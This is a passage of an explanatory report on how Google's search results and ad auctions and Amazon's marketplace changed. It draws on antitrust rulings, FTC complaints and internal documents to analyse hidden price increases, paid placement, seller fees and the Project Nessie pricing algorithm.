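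Gomes left his post about a year after the emergency. In June 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Raghavan in charge of both search and advertising. Raghavan had himself warned that the company was pushing too hard, though critics often present his appointment as a victory for the advertising side. The change mattered more for how decisions were made, because with one person responsible for both, the head of search could no longer object to the head of advertising as an equal, as he could in 2019. Nick Fox, who had taken part in the 2019 emails, succeeded Raghavan in October 2024.

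### What bad results would cost Google

In 2020 Google studied what would happen to its search revenue if its results became much worse. In his August 2024 opinion, Judge Mehta wrote that the study showed Google could significantly reduce quality without losing revenue. Economists and courts often treat the power to raise prices without losing customers as a sign of monopoly. Mehta applied the same reasoning to quality and concluded that only a monopolist could change its product without worrying that users would leave.

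Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years and says he set up the experiments, disputed this in May 2025 in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable. He thought Judge Mehta had mistaken big numbers for small ones, and agreed with a reader that Mehta seemed to have treated a 1 percent loss as basically zero. Google earned about $104 billion from search advertising in 2020, so 1 percent of that would be about $1 billion a year.

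Moulton also argued that quality matters more than the data suggest, because both quality and growth are very hard to measure. If half of the variation in a quality score is random error, simply comparing that score with growth will show only about half of the real effect. He added that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse, and that effects over a few weeks can be the opposite of effects over years. A short experiment might therefore miss users who would leave later.

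He also complained that Google ran such experiments because it was obsessed with improving its product, yet the court had used them to argue that it had no incentive to improve it. But a company that cared only about profit would also want to know what bad results would cost it, so the experiments fit either motive.

Both men could be right about the 1 percent. A billion dollars a year is a good reason to keep engineers working on ranking. But it is also a small loss for a large drop in quality, and a company would gain overall if it could earn 2 percent more by crowding the results with ads. The study is relevant to how free Google was to make search worse, but it doesn't establish whether Google did so.

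### Have the results got worse?

Google said in a filing after the trial that its search quality had "continuously improved" over 25 years and that it set yearly goals for raising its "information satisfaction" score, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024). Moulton thinks people complain because their expectations keep rising and because the market for writing good web pages has almost disappeared. The loss of that market would make results worse even if Google's ranking got better every year. But the "information satisfaction" score is Google's own measure, and better ranking of the available pages doesn't help people who have to scroll past more ads to reach them.

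For years the best-known independent evidence was *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), a German study by Bevendorff and colleagues that followed the results of 7,392 product-review searches for a year. Most of the high-ranking reviews earned a commission when readers bought something, and many were spam, according to 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Higher-ranking pages tended to have worse text, as Fortune (2024) also reported.

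The researchers found the same problem on Bing and DuckDuckGo, and Google's updates helped for a while before spammers adapted. The study doesn't show that Google decided to let its results decline, as many headlines implied. Searches for product reviews also attract far more spam than most searches do, and one year of data can't show how the results compared with those of 2005.

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that appear above the ordinary results. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link within the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Fewer clicks are a clear loss for publishers, but the effect on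 users is ambiguous, since a person who stops clicking may have found the answer at once or may have believed a wrong one.

The effects on Google's traffic don't settle the question either. Mehta found that US searches had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since Google introduced AI Overviews, and thought the feature might have strengthened Google's position. But by Gomes's argument, searches could rise because people like the summaries and ask more questions, or because they have to search again to check them.

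WalletHub, a personal finance website that competes for places in Google's results, has argued that Google deliberately lets search quality decline. It cites an estimate that only 36 percent of US searches lead to a website that Google doesn't own and that doesn't pay it for ads, according to MediaPost's *Google Ads*. Google replied that it leads the industry in search quality and ad labelling. The 36 percent excludes searches where people found what they needed on Google's own page, so it is a better measure of where traffic goes than of search quality.

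The evidence about ads is clearer. Sanderson compared archived results for "hotel" from four years:

| Year | Ads on the results page for "hotel" |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Two at the top, in coloured boxes |
| 2013 | Many more, in a coloured box and a separate column on the right |
| 2016 | No separate column; ads at the top look more like ordinary results |
| 2024 | Sponsored links fill much of the screen before the main results |

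This is only one search term, and hotels pay well for ads. But Fox described the same thing from inside Google, writing in the 2019 emails that the advertising team's methods had produced "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries", along with strong revenue growth.

The evidence shows that users see more ads than they once did on some commercial searches, and that the ads are harder to tell from results. Nobody has shown that Google's unpaid results are worse than they used to be, or that Google weakened its ranking to make money. Google Search therefore counts as a reversal only because of its ads, and even for those the evidence about timing is imperfect. Google had removed the separate column by 2016, and Fox was complaining about screens full of ads before Dischler announced the code yellow, so the code yellow can't have started the trend. Raghavan's warning dates the stronger pressure to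 somewhere between 2016 and 2018.

### The remedies and the appeals

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, Chrome or its AI products. Google may still pay Apple and others for default placement, but it can't make those payments depend on keeping the placement for more than a year. It must give qualified competitors some of its data on web pages and on how people use search, and sell them search results and ads while they build their own systems. It must also disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

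The government had asked for much more. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, saying the company hadn't used the browser to break the law. He also declined to require screens on which users choose a search engine, because the evidence hadn't shown that they increase competition. That fits the small effect Allcott and colleagues measured. He allowed the payments to continue because ending them could badly hurt, and in some cases cripple, the companies that receive them.

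Chatbots, which hardly featured in the original trial, also influenced Mehta. An Apple executive, Eddy Cue, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. If people start to take their questions elsewhere, bad results will harm Google more than they did in 2020. But Mehta also found that chatbots had not yet taken over commercial searches, which attract the most valuable ads.

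The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026 and will last six years. But by May Google had not had to share any data, because the committee overseeing the process had yet to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who counted as a competitor, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

Google filed its notice of appeal in January. The Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs the day the remedies took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In August the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a research and advocacy group, urged the court to uphold the verdict but ban payments for default placement, because Mehta had condemned them in his first opinion but then left them in place. When the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal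 for the United States* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) on 21 October, the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

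## Google's ad auction: price rises advertisers did not trace to Google

Google sells the ads on its results pages in an auction that runs every time someone searches. Advertisers choose their bids, and Google sets the rules that turn those bids into prices. When Google changes the rules in a way that raises prices, the increase looks to advertisers like the result of rivals' bids. In his August 2024 opinion, Judge Mehta found that Google had adjusted the rules for years in ways that made text ads more expensive.

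A text ad is a headline, a short description and a link, with no picture. Mehta found that Google had a monopoly in text ads on general search engines, but not in search advertising as a whole, where Amazon and others also compete.

### How the auction sets a price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays just enough to beat the second-highest bid. If two collectors bid $100 and $70 for a vase, the first gets it for just over $70. Her bid affects whether she wins but not how much she pays if she does, so she can safely bid what the vase is worth to her and keep the difference between that and the price.

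Google can't simply rank ads by their bids, because advertisers pay only when someone clicks. A $5 bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing. Google therefore gives each ad a score, which Mehta's opinion describes as

score = bid × predicted click rate − cost of future ad blindness.

The predicted click rate is the share of searchers Google expects to click on the ad. Ad blindness is the habit of ignoring ads, which people develop after seeing too many bad ones. The last term makes the formula a small case of instrumental cooperation, because it gives users some protection from bad ads but measures their annoyance only by the clicks Google will lose later. An ad that irritated people without making them click less in future would carry no penalty.

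This invented example leaves out the last term. Advertisers A and B each bid $2 a click. Google expects 20 percent of searchers to click on A's ad and 10 percent to click on B's. A scores 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 and B scores 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so A gets the top place. A pays only the bid it would need to match B's score, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.20 = $1 a click. If a click is worth $2 to A, A keeps a surplus of $1 a click.

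### The three pricing knobs

Google executives agreed at trial that the company had "pricing knobs" or "tunings" that could affect what advertisers paid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*. That presentation is advocacy for one side, but much of it consists of Google's own documents and sworn answers. Mehta's opinion covers three of the knobs.

Squashing raises the runner-up's predicted click rate above Google's actual estimate. If Google treats B's click rate as 0.15 instead of 0.10, B's score rises to 0.30, and A has to pay 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = $1.50 a click, up from $1.00. A's ad, A's position and B's bid have not changed. The extra 50 cents go to Google, and B gains nothing.

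Squashing can also change which ad comes first. Suppose B bids $3. With its true click rate, B scores 0.30 and loses to A. With the artificial rate, it scores 0.45 and takes the top place, although searchers are only half as likely to click on its ad. Google may then earn less. For every 100 searches, it earns about $27 from B (10 clicks at about $2.67) instead of $30 from A (20 clicks at $1.50). So Google has to weigh higher prices in some auctions against a worse order of ads in others. The government's closing presentation opened with several short quotations, including one that describes this trade-off: "Rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue".

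In 2017 Google introduced format pricing, a charge for extra links. Suppose the links raise A's click rate from 0.20 to 0.25. Under the basic rule, A then needs to bid only 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80 cents to stay level with B, down from $1. For every 100 searches, A used to pay $20 for 20 clicks and now gets 25 clicks for the same $20. If Google adds a charge that brings the price back to $1 a click, A pays $25 for those 25 clicks. This charge is easier to defend than squashing because the links do bring in customers, but advertisers had been getting those customers without paying more.

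The third knob is a randomised auction, which Google introduced in 2019. When the two leading ads had similar scores, Google sometimes put the runner-up first at random. Suppose the scores are 0.40 and 0.38, and Google swaps the ads in a third of such auctions. The higher-scoring advertiser loses the top place a third of the time unless it bids enough to widen the gap. Its higher bid also raises the price for any advertiser that has to beat it. Google's role is harder to see here than with the other two knobs, because advertisers raise their own bids.

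### What Google learned by raising prices

Google tested how advertisers would react before it relied on these changes. In an experiment called Gamma Yellow, it raised prices for 15 percent of advertisers and watched them for six weeks. They bought less in response, but half of the initial revenue gain lasted.

Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, described a similar result from experiments in which Google raised or lowered prices. When it raised them by 10 percent, revenue rose by 5 percent. If advertisers had been buying 100 clicks at $1 each, they would now spend $105 on about 95 clicks at $1.10 each. Google would earn $5 more while delivering fewer clicks. Since an extra ad costs Google very little to show, almost any price increase is profitable when advertisers respond this weakly.

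Six-week tests may be too short to show advertisers' full reaction, because a company might set its advertising budget once a year. In a 2019 document, Google staff wrote that a longer experiment had found the same response, and called this "a key reassuring piece of evidence". Another study had confirmed that advertisers notice and react to price changes within a few weeks.

Google ran other pricing experiments under the names Momiji and Kabocha. When it tested the randomised auction in 2019, the cost per click rose by 5.91 percent on computers and 4.85 percent on phones. Jerry Dischler, the advertising executive who declared the code yellow that year, testified that some changes had raised prices by 5 percent for the typical advertiser, and that such increases usually raised revenue. In an earlier deposition, he said he had no reason to doubt that revenue would also rise after a 15 percent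 increase.

The cost per click of Google's US search ads more than doubled between 2013 and 2021, by the index the government's lawyers used, while US consumer prices rose by about a sixth. Mark Israel, an economist who testified for Google, agreed that ad prices had risen on average but said the size of the increase depended a lot on the index. Google's adjustments to the auction probably don't account for all of the increase. If websites get better at turning visitors into buyers, a click is worth more and advertisers bid more for it, even if Google changes nothing. The experiments are better evidence than the long-run trend because they compare advertisers who faced a changed auction with advertisers who faced the unchanged one over the same period.

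### Keeping increases within the noise

Advertisers' prices move constantly as rivals enter, leave or change their bids. In 2017 Google staff planned to discuss whether they wanted to raise prices, whether that was all right, and how they would do it. In notes that the U.S. Department of Justice displayed in its closing presentation, they called a 10 percent increase "safe". Advertisers who accounted for half of all spending already saw prices change by more than that in an ordinary week. The staff added that Google had made changes of 15 percent "and heard nothing", and that Gamma Yellow had averaged 20 percent on mobile phones.

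Mehta found that Google took care to avoid "blowback" and raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's ordinary price fluctuations. Four successive increases of 5 percent, for example, raise a price by almost 22 percent.

Google could see these effects when its customers couldn't, because it had data on all of them. Suppose each advertiser's weekly price typically swings by 10 percent for unrelated reasons. One advertiser would have little chance of spotting a 5 percent increase in that week's figures. But if Google averages over 10,000 advertisers whose prices swing independently, the typical error falls to 0.1 percent, and a 5 percent increase is easy to detect.

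Advertisers noticed that prices were moving but rarely blamed Google. According to a Google study that Mehta cited, they attributed 85 percent of price shifts to their own actions, competition or the season. A florist, for example, might think a rival was bidding more before Valentine's Day and so see no reason to be angry with Google.

When customers don't trace a price rise to the firm, the penalty that deters exploitation in Cabral's model is weaker. In the earlier numerical example, the firm served its users well as long as their anger would cost it more than 1.5 a period. If customers blame the firm for at most 15 percent of what it does to them, a loss of 6 falls to at most 0.9, and exploitation becomes profitable even if every customer is free to leave. Concealment can thus have the same effect as lock-in. This is only an illustration, because the 85 percent figure refers to price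 changes, not to anger.

Concealing its role in the price increases protected Google from complaints and lost trust. But even advertisers who blamed the season bought fewer clicks when the price went up, which is why half of the gain disappeared.

Under "perfect prices", one commenter in the 2017 notes wrote, "1 penny less than the breaking point is the right amount". The commenter also wrote that advertisers were paying at least 20 percent less than they were willing to. By that standard, A in the example should pay $1.99 for a click worth $2. A second-price auction normally leaves the winner some of the benefit, but this standard would leave it only one cent. The notes show some staff treating what advertisers gained from the auction as money Google had failed to collect, though they don't show that Google adopted the idea as policy.

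### Less control and less information

Advertisers choose keywords, the search terms they want their ads to appear for. Google can also match the ads to searches worded differently. Before 2014, advertisers could opt out of this and pay only for searches that used their exact keyword or a minor grammatical variant. Google then removed the opt-out, although advertisers who used it accounted for about 25 percent of revenue.

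Looser matching puts more bidders into each auction, which Google calls "thickening". If A is the only advertiser bidding on a search, it pays just the minimum price, say 30 cents a click. If looser matching brings B into the auction, A pays $1.00, as in the first example. This can happen even if B never wanted to appear there and A chose the phrase because nobody else had.

Some of the extra clicks are also useless. A plumber who bids on "pipe repair" might pay for clicks from people who want their bagpipes repaired. He can add "bagpipe" to his negative keywords, which block his ad from searches containing them, but first he has to know that such searches are happening.

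Google gives advertisers search query reports, which list the searches that led to their ads and how the ads performed. In 2020, it cut the information on searches that produced few clicks, citing users' privacy. The change may well have protected some people, since a rare search can identify the person who made it. But it also made it harder for advertisers to find rare and irrelevant searches, which are the ones they most need to see.

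Mehta treated both changes as effects of Google's monopoly. He wrote that the cut to the reports was small but revealed "a monopolist unconcerned" about taking away advertisers' control over which auctions they entered and which ads they bought. The loss of the opt-out more clearly worsened advertisers' terms, because they had chosen to use it and Google gained from removing it.

### Google's defence

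Google argued that its changes to the auction had purposes other than revenue. Squashing could help smaller advertisers compete with big ones that had long records of clicks. Google's predicted click rates can also be wrong, particularly for new ads. If Google relied on them fully, an established advertiser could hold the top place cheaply while a newcomer with a better ad never got the chance to prove it.

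These arguments have some merit. A search engine has to try new ads to learn about them, and occasionally showing the runner-up first is one way to do that. Adam Juda, a Google vice-president who worked on ads, testified that he would describe the company's aim as "coming up with better prices or more fair prices", though the new prices were higher than the old ones.

Mehta found, though, that Google raised prices intentionally. He based this on the company's conduct. It raised prices in small steps, rarely announced the changes and took care that advertisers wouldn't notice them. A correction for uncertain click rates should be as large as the uncertainty, so there is no reason to keep it small enough to pass for noise. The question on the 2017 agenda was also whether Google wanted to raise prices, not whether its estimates were wrong. And squashing helps a small advertiser only if it changes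 the order of the ads. Otherwise, the big advertiser just pays Google more.

The evidence doesn't rule out mixed motives. An engineer may have wanted to give newcomers a chance while a manager wanted to meet a revenue target. The same setting could do both, but only meeting the revenue target required secrecy.

### Why the pressure grew

From 2010 to 2018, Google's search ads team consistently met its goal of about 20 percent revenue growth. For a long time, much of that growth came from people searching more. By 2018, according to a presentation from that year in the U.S. Department of Justice's slides, the number of searches was contributing less to growth, and revenue per thousand searches had become "the dominant growth driver".

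A steady target for revenue growth became harder for Google to meet as growth in searches slowed. If searches grow by 12 percent a year, revenue grows by 20 percent as long as each search earns about 7 percent more. If searches grow by only 5 percent, each one has to earn about 14 percent more, which can come from showing more ads, getting more clicks on them or charging more per click. Keeping the same target was therefore enough to put more pressure on advertisers, even if Google became no greedier.

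This is the change in incentives needed for the free links to count as a reversal. It fits the charge for the links in 2017 and the randomised auction in 2019, though the slowdown was gradual and has no exact date. It does not explain the loss of the keyword opt-out in 2014. The evidence on that decision shows Google's power but no particular change that prompted it.

Google also had little competition to restrain it. "We never really had market pressure to clean up advertising," Dischler wrote in 2016. Google told the court that it didn't regularly compare its search ad prices with those of other sellers, and Juda couldn't think of anyone there who had analysed Bing's. Such a lack of comparison would be strong evidence of market power in an ordinary shop, though it is weaker evidence in an auction, where the bids already reflect what advertisers could get elsewhere. Still, Google chose how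 to set the auction's pricing knobs, and rivals' prices would have mattered to that choice if advertisers had been likely to leave.

Google staff wrote in 2017 that Japan was unique among their major markets because Yahoo Japan competed with Google head-to-head. They said advertisers there split their budgets between the two, which put less pressure on prices in Google's auctions. The government presented this as proof that competition lowers prices. The weaker bidding that the staff described would lower prices even if Google treated Japanese advertisers no better than American ones.

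### The order to disclose auction changes

The government and the states asked for four remedies to help advertisers. They got one, as Mehta explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies:

| Request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller search query reports | Refused | It went far beyond what Google had removed, with little evidence that it would increase competition |
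| A true exact-match option | Refused | Google had ended it over ten years earlier, and there was little evidence of a current need |
| Real-time export of all ad data | Refused | It had no connection to the violation |
| Disclosure of auction changes | Granted in part | Google had raised prices through changes that advertisers couldn't see |

The exact-match request failed partly because advertising had changed. Many advertisers now let Google's software choose their bids, and a Google executive testified that this largely removed the need for exact matching. The government's expert, Kinshuk Jerath, replied that software which adjusts bids doesn't decide which searches an ad should match. Mehta found Jerath's argument too weak to support the request and saw strong evidence on Google's side. He wouldn't order a change to Google's product without a persuasive reason to think it would help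 competition. So advertisers regained neither of the things he had found Google took from them. They may also depend more on Google now, since they rely on its software to bid in its auction.

Google also opposed the disclosure requirement, arguing that it would be a heavy burden and might reveal trade secrets. Reporting every change could mean thousands of reports a year. Mehta therefore limited the duty to important changes, such as those that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than a set percentage. He left it to the government and the Technical Committee, a group of experts who help enforce the judgment, to set that percentage.

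If the reporting threshold were 5 percent, Google could raise prices by 17 percent through four increases of 4 percent each and report none of them. A rule that added up the changes over a year would close this loophole.

The two sides then disagreed about the wording of the auction clause, and Google (2025) asked the court to adopt its own version. Mehta settled the dispute in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, which accompanied the final judgment on 5 December. The clause, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), requires Google to report important changes periodically to the committee and the plaintiffs. For each change, Google must supply either its public notice or "a statement why no public disclosure is necessary", so the clause doesn't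 itself make Google tell advertisers about every important change.

Before that duty applies, the plaintiffs must propose to the court, with the committee's advice, which changes Google has to report and how. On 4 May 2026 they still had no proposal ready. The committee had only three of its five members, and they had been fully at work for only five weeks. It also needed an agreement on access to Google's source code and algorithms, and Google had sent a first draft on 14 April. In mid-August the parties were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's members and staff, according to a status report published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

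Mehta had expected that setting up the committee would take one of the judgment's six years. The pending appeals could also change or overturn the order before Google reports any auction changes under it.

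## Amazon's marketplace: paid placement, seller fees and a price-raising algorithm

Amazon opened as an online bookshop in 1995 and began letting other merchants sell on its site in 2000. It now sells its own goods at prices it sets, and on the same pages it lets other merchants set their own prices and charges them fees. Amazon told investors that its own goods made up 40 percent of the units sold in the second quarter of 2023.

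### Low prices against the short-term numbers

For two decades Amazon made little or no profit. According to its annual reports, it made its first full-year profit in 2003, earning $35 million on sales of $5.3 billion, and in 2014 it lost $241 million on sales of $89 billion.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then chief executive, explained the low prices in his letter to shareholders for 2005. He judged that steady cuts would win so much business over five or ten years that Amazon would end up worth more. He acknowledged that Amazon's short-term data on how shoppers respond to prices always showed that "the smart move is to raise prices", because a cut rarely brought in enough extra sales to pay for itself.

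This is a public statement of instrumental cooperation, in which Amazon gives shoppers low prices because doing so will enrich the company later. Bezos may also have had other reasons. But the policy depended on Amazon putting a judgement about the long run ahead of its own measurements, so shoppers could expect higher prices if managers began to follow the measurements instead.

Early search results also served shoppers well. Amazon says its first search system was basic and favoured products with many reviews, good reviews, and high click and purchase rates. Sellers could reach the top of the page by offering something people liked, and they paid only a selling fee and a referral fee (a commission on each sale).

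### The government's lawsuits

Most of the inside evidence about what changed comes from a lawsuit against Amazon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, filed it with 17 states in September 2023. A less redacted version of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), released that November, quotes many internal Amazon documents. However, the plaintiffs chose the quotations, and no court has yet decided whether their account is true.

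Judge John Chun let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He later moved the trial from October 2026 to 29 March 2027 (MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). In October 2026 the two sides argued over postponing it again, because a California judge had called the January start of that state's own case unrealistic (Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Amazon also asked Chun that month to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. As of 30 November, the trial was still set for March (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026). Chun will decide the case without a jury.

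Courts made three rulings in related cases in 2026, none of which settles whether Amazon broke the law. In April a California court denied Amazon summary judgment on a key part of its defence, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026). In August a California judge refused to order Amazon to stop the alleged price-fixing, because the state hadn't shown it was still happening (Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*). In October a federal judge in Seattle let some shoppers sue as a group over prices they paid on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces (Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*).

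### Paid placement enters search

Amazon has run ads in its store since 2006, but the FTC dates the important change to 2014, when Amazon planned to make more money from its results pages and began auctioning ad slots to sellers instead of selling them directly. Late that year, Bezos told senior executives "to go big, very big" on ads. The FTC alleges that by 2017 one giant ad filled the top of the results page. The share of desktop searches with an ad at the top had more than doubled within one year.

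Amazon's US advertising revenue was $1 billion in 2015, according to the complaint. Its advertising revenue in 2025 was about $68 billion, according to Gizmodo, although that figure covers every kind of ad it sells.

Amazon says it introduced ads partly because established products had so many reviews and sales that new ones could hardly appear in its rankings. People who searched for phone cables, for example, saw cables that had sold well for years and not the newly invented portable charger. Any ranking based on past popularity has this problem. But selling placements solves it only for new products whose makers can pay, and established sellers can buy the placements too. Amazon could instead have given every new product some free exposure and kept showing those that people liked.

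The new-product argument doesn't explain why Amazon would accept irrelevant ads. Its staff called an ad a "defect" if it had little or no connection to the search. The FTC alleges that Bezos told executives at a meeting to "[a]ccept more defects", because showing more ads brought in more than Amazon lost by annoying shoppers. One executive collected examples, including a search for water bottles that returned an ad for buck urine, which hunters use to attract deer.

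A hypothetical example shows why this could be profitable. Suppose 1,000 searches lead to 100 purchases, and Amazon makes a $3 profit on each, or $300 in total. It then adds ads that bring in $40 but make the page worse, so purchases fall to 98 and the profit from them falls to $294. Amazon now makes $334, which is $34 more than before, but two people leave without what they wanted and many others take longer to find it.

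According to the FTC, showing more ads in Amazon's experiments reduced purchases and made more people abandon their searches, but advertising revenue "vastly outweighed" these harms in the short term. Amazon eventually added a "cost of defect" to its ad auction, which counted a shopper's annoyance only to the extent that it cost the company money, like the penalty for ad blindness in Google's formula. Senior executives rejected stricter limits based on relevance.

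Bezos warned in his letter for 2005 that choices that raised immediate profit would look best in short-term data. If the FTC is right, Amazon followed short-term data when it sold ads a decade later, though the company had ignored such data when it set prices in 2005.

Most of the dated evidence about defects is from 2018 or earlier, and the ads may have improved since. Amazon says that by 2019 it was using machine learning to judge relevance across all its store ads. It estimates that shoppers are 58 percent more likely to see an ad for something they would consider than if it ranked ads by bid alone. That estimate compares two ways of ranking ads, so it doesn't show whether shoppers would be better off with fewer ads on the page.

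### What sellers pay

Many sellers also pay for Fulfillment by Amazon, in which Amazon stores, packs and delivers their goods. The FTC said Amazon's average take rate for these sellers rose from 27.6 percent in 2014 to almost half by 2022. Marketplace Pulse, a research firm, reached a similar result from a sample of sellers' accounts in *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue* (2023).

| Who computed it | Earlier share of sales | Share in 2022 |
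|---|---|---|
| FTC, from Amazon's records | 27.6 percent (2014) | almost half |
| Marketplace Pulse, from a sample of sellers | about 35 percent (2016) | about 52 percent |

According to Marketplace Pulse, a typical seller paid Amazon a 15 percent referral fee, 20 to 35 percent for fulfilment and up to 15 percent for advertising. The referral fee had barely changed, so most of the increase in sellers' total fees came from fulfilment and advertising.

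Part of the take rate pays for services that sellers would have had to buy anyway. If Amazon keeps $10 of a $20 sale, for example, it might spend $5 of that storing and delivering the product. The average take rate can also rise without any increase in fees if sellers move to cheaper goods. A $4 delivery fee is 10 percent of the price of a $40 lamp but 25 percent of the price of a $16 one. The FTC says that sellers were paying more for "essentially the same services". It also says that average fulfilment fees rose by about 30 percent between 2020 and 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 13 percent over the same period, but warehouses and delivery had become more expensive too.

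Advertising is harder to defend as payment for a service. Suppose ten sellers of similar lamps share the first page. One buys an ad and moves to the top, so the others buy ads to get their places back. Once all ten advertise, the order may be much the same as before, but each seller now pays Amazon for a place that used to be free. A seller who stops advertising while the others continue will drop down the page.

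More sales don't necessarily make up for higher fees. If a seller has $100,000 in sales, spends $45,000 on goods and pays Amazon 27.6 percent of sales, she has about $27,000 left. If her sales and the cost of her goods double but Amazon takes half of sales, she has $10,000 left. In a 2021 survey that the FTC cites, fewer than 10 percent of sellers were satisfied with cost and profitability on Amazon.

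### Why sellers can't undercut Amazon elsewhere

Sellers can list the same goods on other sites, which ought to limit Amazon's fees. The FTC alleges that Amazon weakened this limit through the Buy Box, the part of a product page with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. Almost 98 percent of purchases go through it. When Amazon's software finds a seller's product at a lower price on another site, it can remove the seller's offer from the box.

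Suppose Amazon takes $9 of a $20 sale, which leaves the seller $11. A rival site charges $4, so she could sell there for $15 and still keep $11. Shoppers would save $5 and the rival would grow. But if the lower price made her lose the Buy Box, she would lose most of her Amazon sales, so she charges $20 on both sites. Shoppers then have no reason to try the rival, which gains little from charging sellers less.

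Amazon has defended the practice as a refusal to recommend bad deals. That makes sense for a single purchase, because a shopper who pays $20 for something on sale elsewhere at $15 has reason to feel cheated. The harm arises when every seller responds by raising the price elsewhere instead of cutting the price on Amazon. In the earlier models' terms, the rule works like a switching cost that Amazon controls, since a seller who makes a rival site more attractive loses sales on Amazon.

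### The invented bidder

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed a second lawsuit, over Amazon's ad prices. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that this is a consumer protection case, not an antitrust one. Amazon had told advertisers for years that it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays about a cent more than the next bid. The FTC alleges that Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price", which one internal document called an "invented auction participant".

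Suppose an advertiser bids $2 a click and needs only $1.20 to beat the next ad. In a second-price auction, she pays about $1.20. If Amazon sets a soft reserve of $1.70, she pays $1.70. If the reserve is $2.30, she still wins but pays her full $2. The ads and their order are the same in all three cases. If she had known she might pay her full bid, she might have bid $1.30.

The FTC alleges that winning bidders for Sponsored Products, the ads that appear among search results, paid their full bid 30 to 40 percent of the time in 2021, 70 percent in 2022 and about 80 percent in 2024. It puts the total cost to advertisers at $20 billion or more, according to Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026).

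Amazon doesn't deny using soft reserves. It says that as its software gave more weight to relevance, relevant ads began to win with lower bids and the best placements sold for less than they were worth, so it introduced the reserves to correct this. It also says the reserves are common in the industry, that nobody pays more than their bid, and that since 2018 the page where advertisers set bids has described a bid as the most they could pay. It says the misleading training materials were old and had few viewers.

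Amazon and the FTC mainly disagree about whether Amazon deceived advertisers and whether it harmed them. Amazon says the average cost of a click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after inflation, while the average winning bid fell by half. If both averages cover the same ads, the share of their bids that winners paid must have at least doubled. For example, an advertiser who bid $2 and paid 80 cents in 2019 would have bid $1 and still paid 80 cents in 2024. Amazon's figures therefore fit the FTC's claim that winners lost much of the discount a second-price auction gives them.

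Advertisers may still have got more for their money than in 2019, since Amazon says the rate at which its ads led to purchases rose by 24 percent from 2021 to 2025. But in a second-price auction they would also have kept the benefit of lower winning bids. Amazon's estimate that they saved over $8 billion doesn't measure that benefit, because it compares the current system with one that picks ads by bid alone, rather than one with the same relevance ranking and no soft reserve.

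The reserve, like Google's hidden price rises, worked better if advertisers didn't notice it. According to Amazon documents that the FTC quotes, disclosure would cause "irrevocable damage to advertiser trust" and a "downward spiral" of lower bids.

This auction comes closest to passing the four-part test on Amazon's own evidence. Amazon describes the earlier pricing rule, the later rule, the software that applied it and the fall in winning bids that led to the change. How much worse off advertisers were is still in dispute.

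### Project Nessie

Amazon raised prices for shoppers more directly through Project Nessie, an algorithm that set prices only for goods Amazon sold itself. The FTC describes it as an exception to Amazon's normal pricing rule. Under that rule, Amazon never changed a price first but matched other shops' prices to the penny, up or down, so that a rival gained no customers by cutting its prices. The FTC alleges that even this rule was meant to discourage price cuts. According to the law firm BCLP, the court found that claim plausible enough to proceed.

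In the early 2010s Amazon tested whether other shops' software was also copying its prices. Staff found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". The FTC says that Nessie then worked in three steps:

1. For each product, it predicted how likely the online shop or shops with the lowest price were to follow if Amazon charged more.
2. Where that was likely enough, it raised Amazon's price.
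3. If the other shops followed, Amazon kept the higher price.

Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a kettle for $30 that costs Amazon $27, and Amazon sells 100 a day, for a profit of $300. Nessie raises the price to $32, and the rival's software matches it. Amazon now sells 90 a day, so its daily revenue falls from $3,000 to $2,880 but its profit rises to $450. According to the complaint, Nessie had the same effect in 2015, raising Amazon's profit by $363 million while reducing its sales revenue.

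Until a rival followed its price increase, Amazon was more expensive and risked losing customers. It judged the risk worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20 percent of the time. If that was the break-even point, Amazon gained as much from one success as it lost from four failures.

This could work without locking shoppers in. They could still compare prices, but comparing no longer saved them anything once the other shop had raised its price too. Amazon also limited and rotated the products involved, which made a pattern harder to spot.

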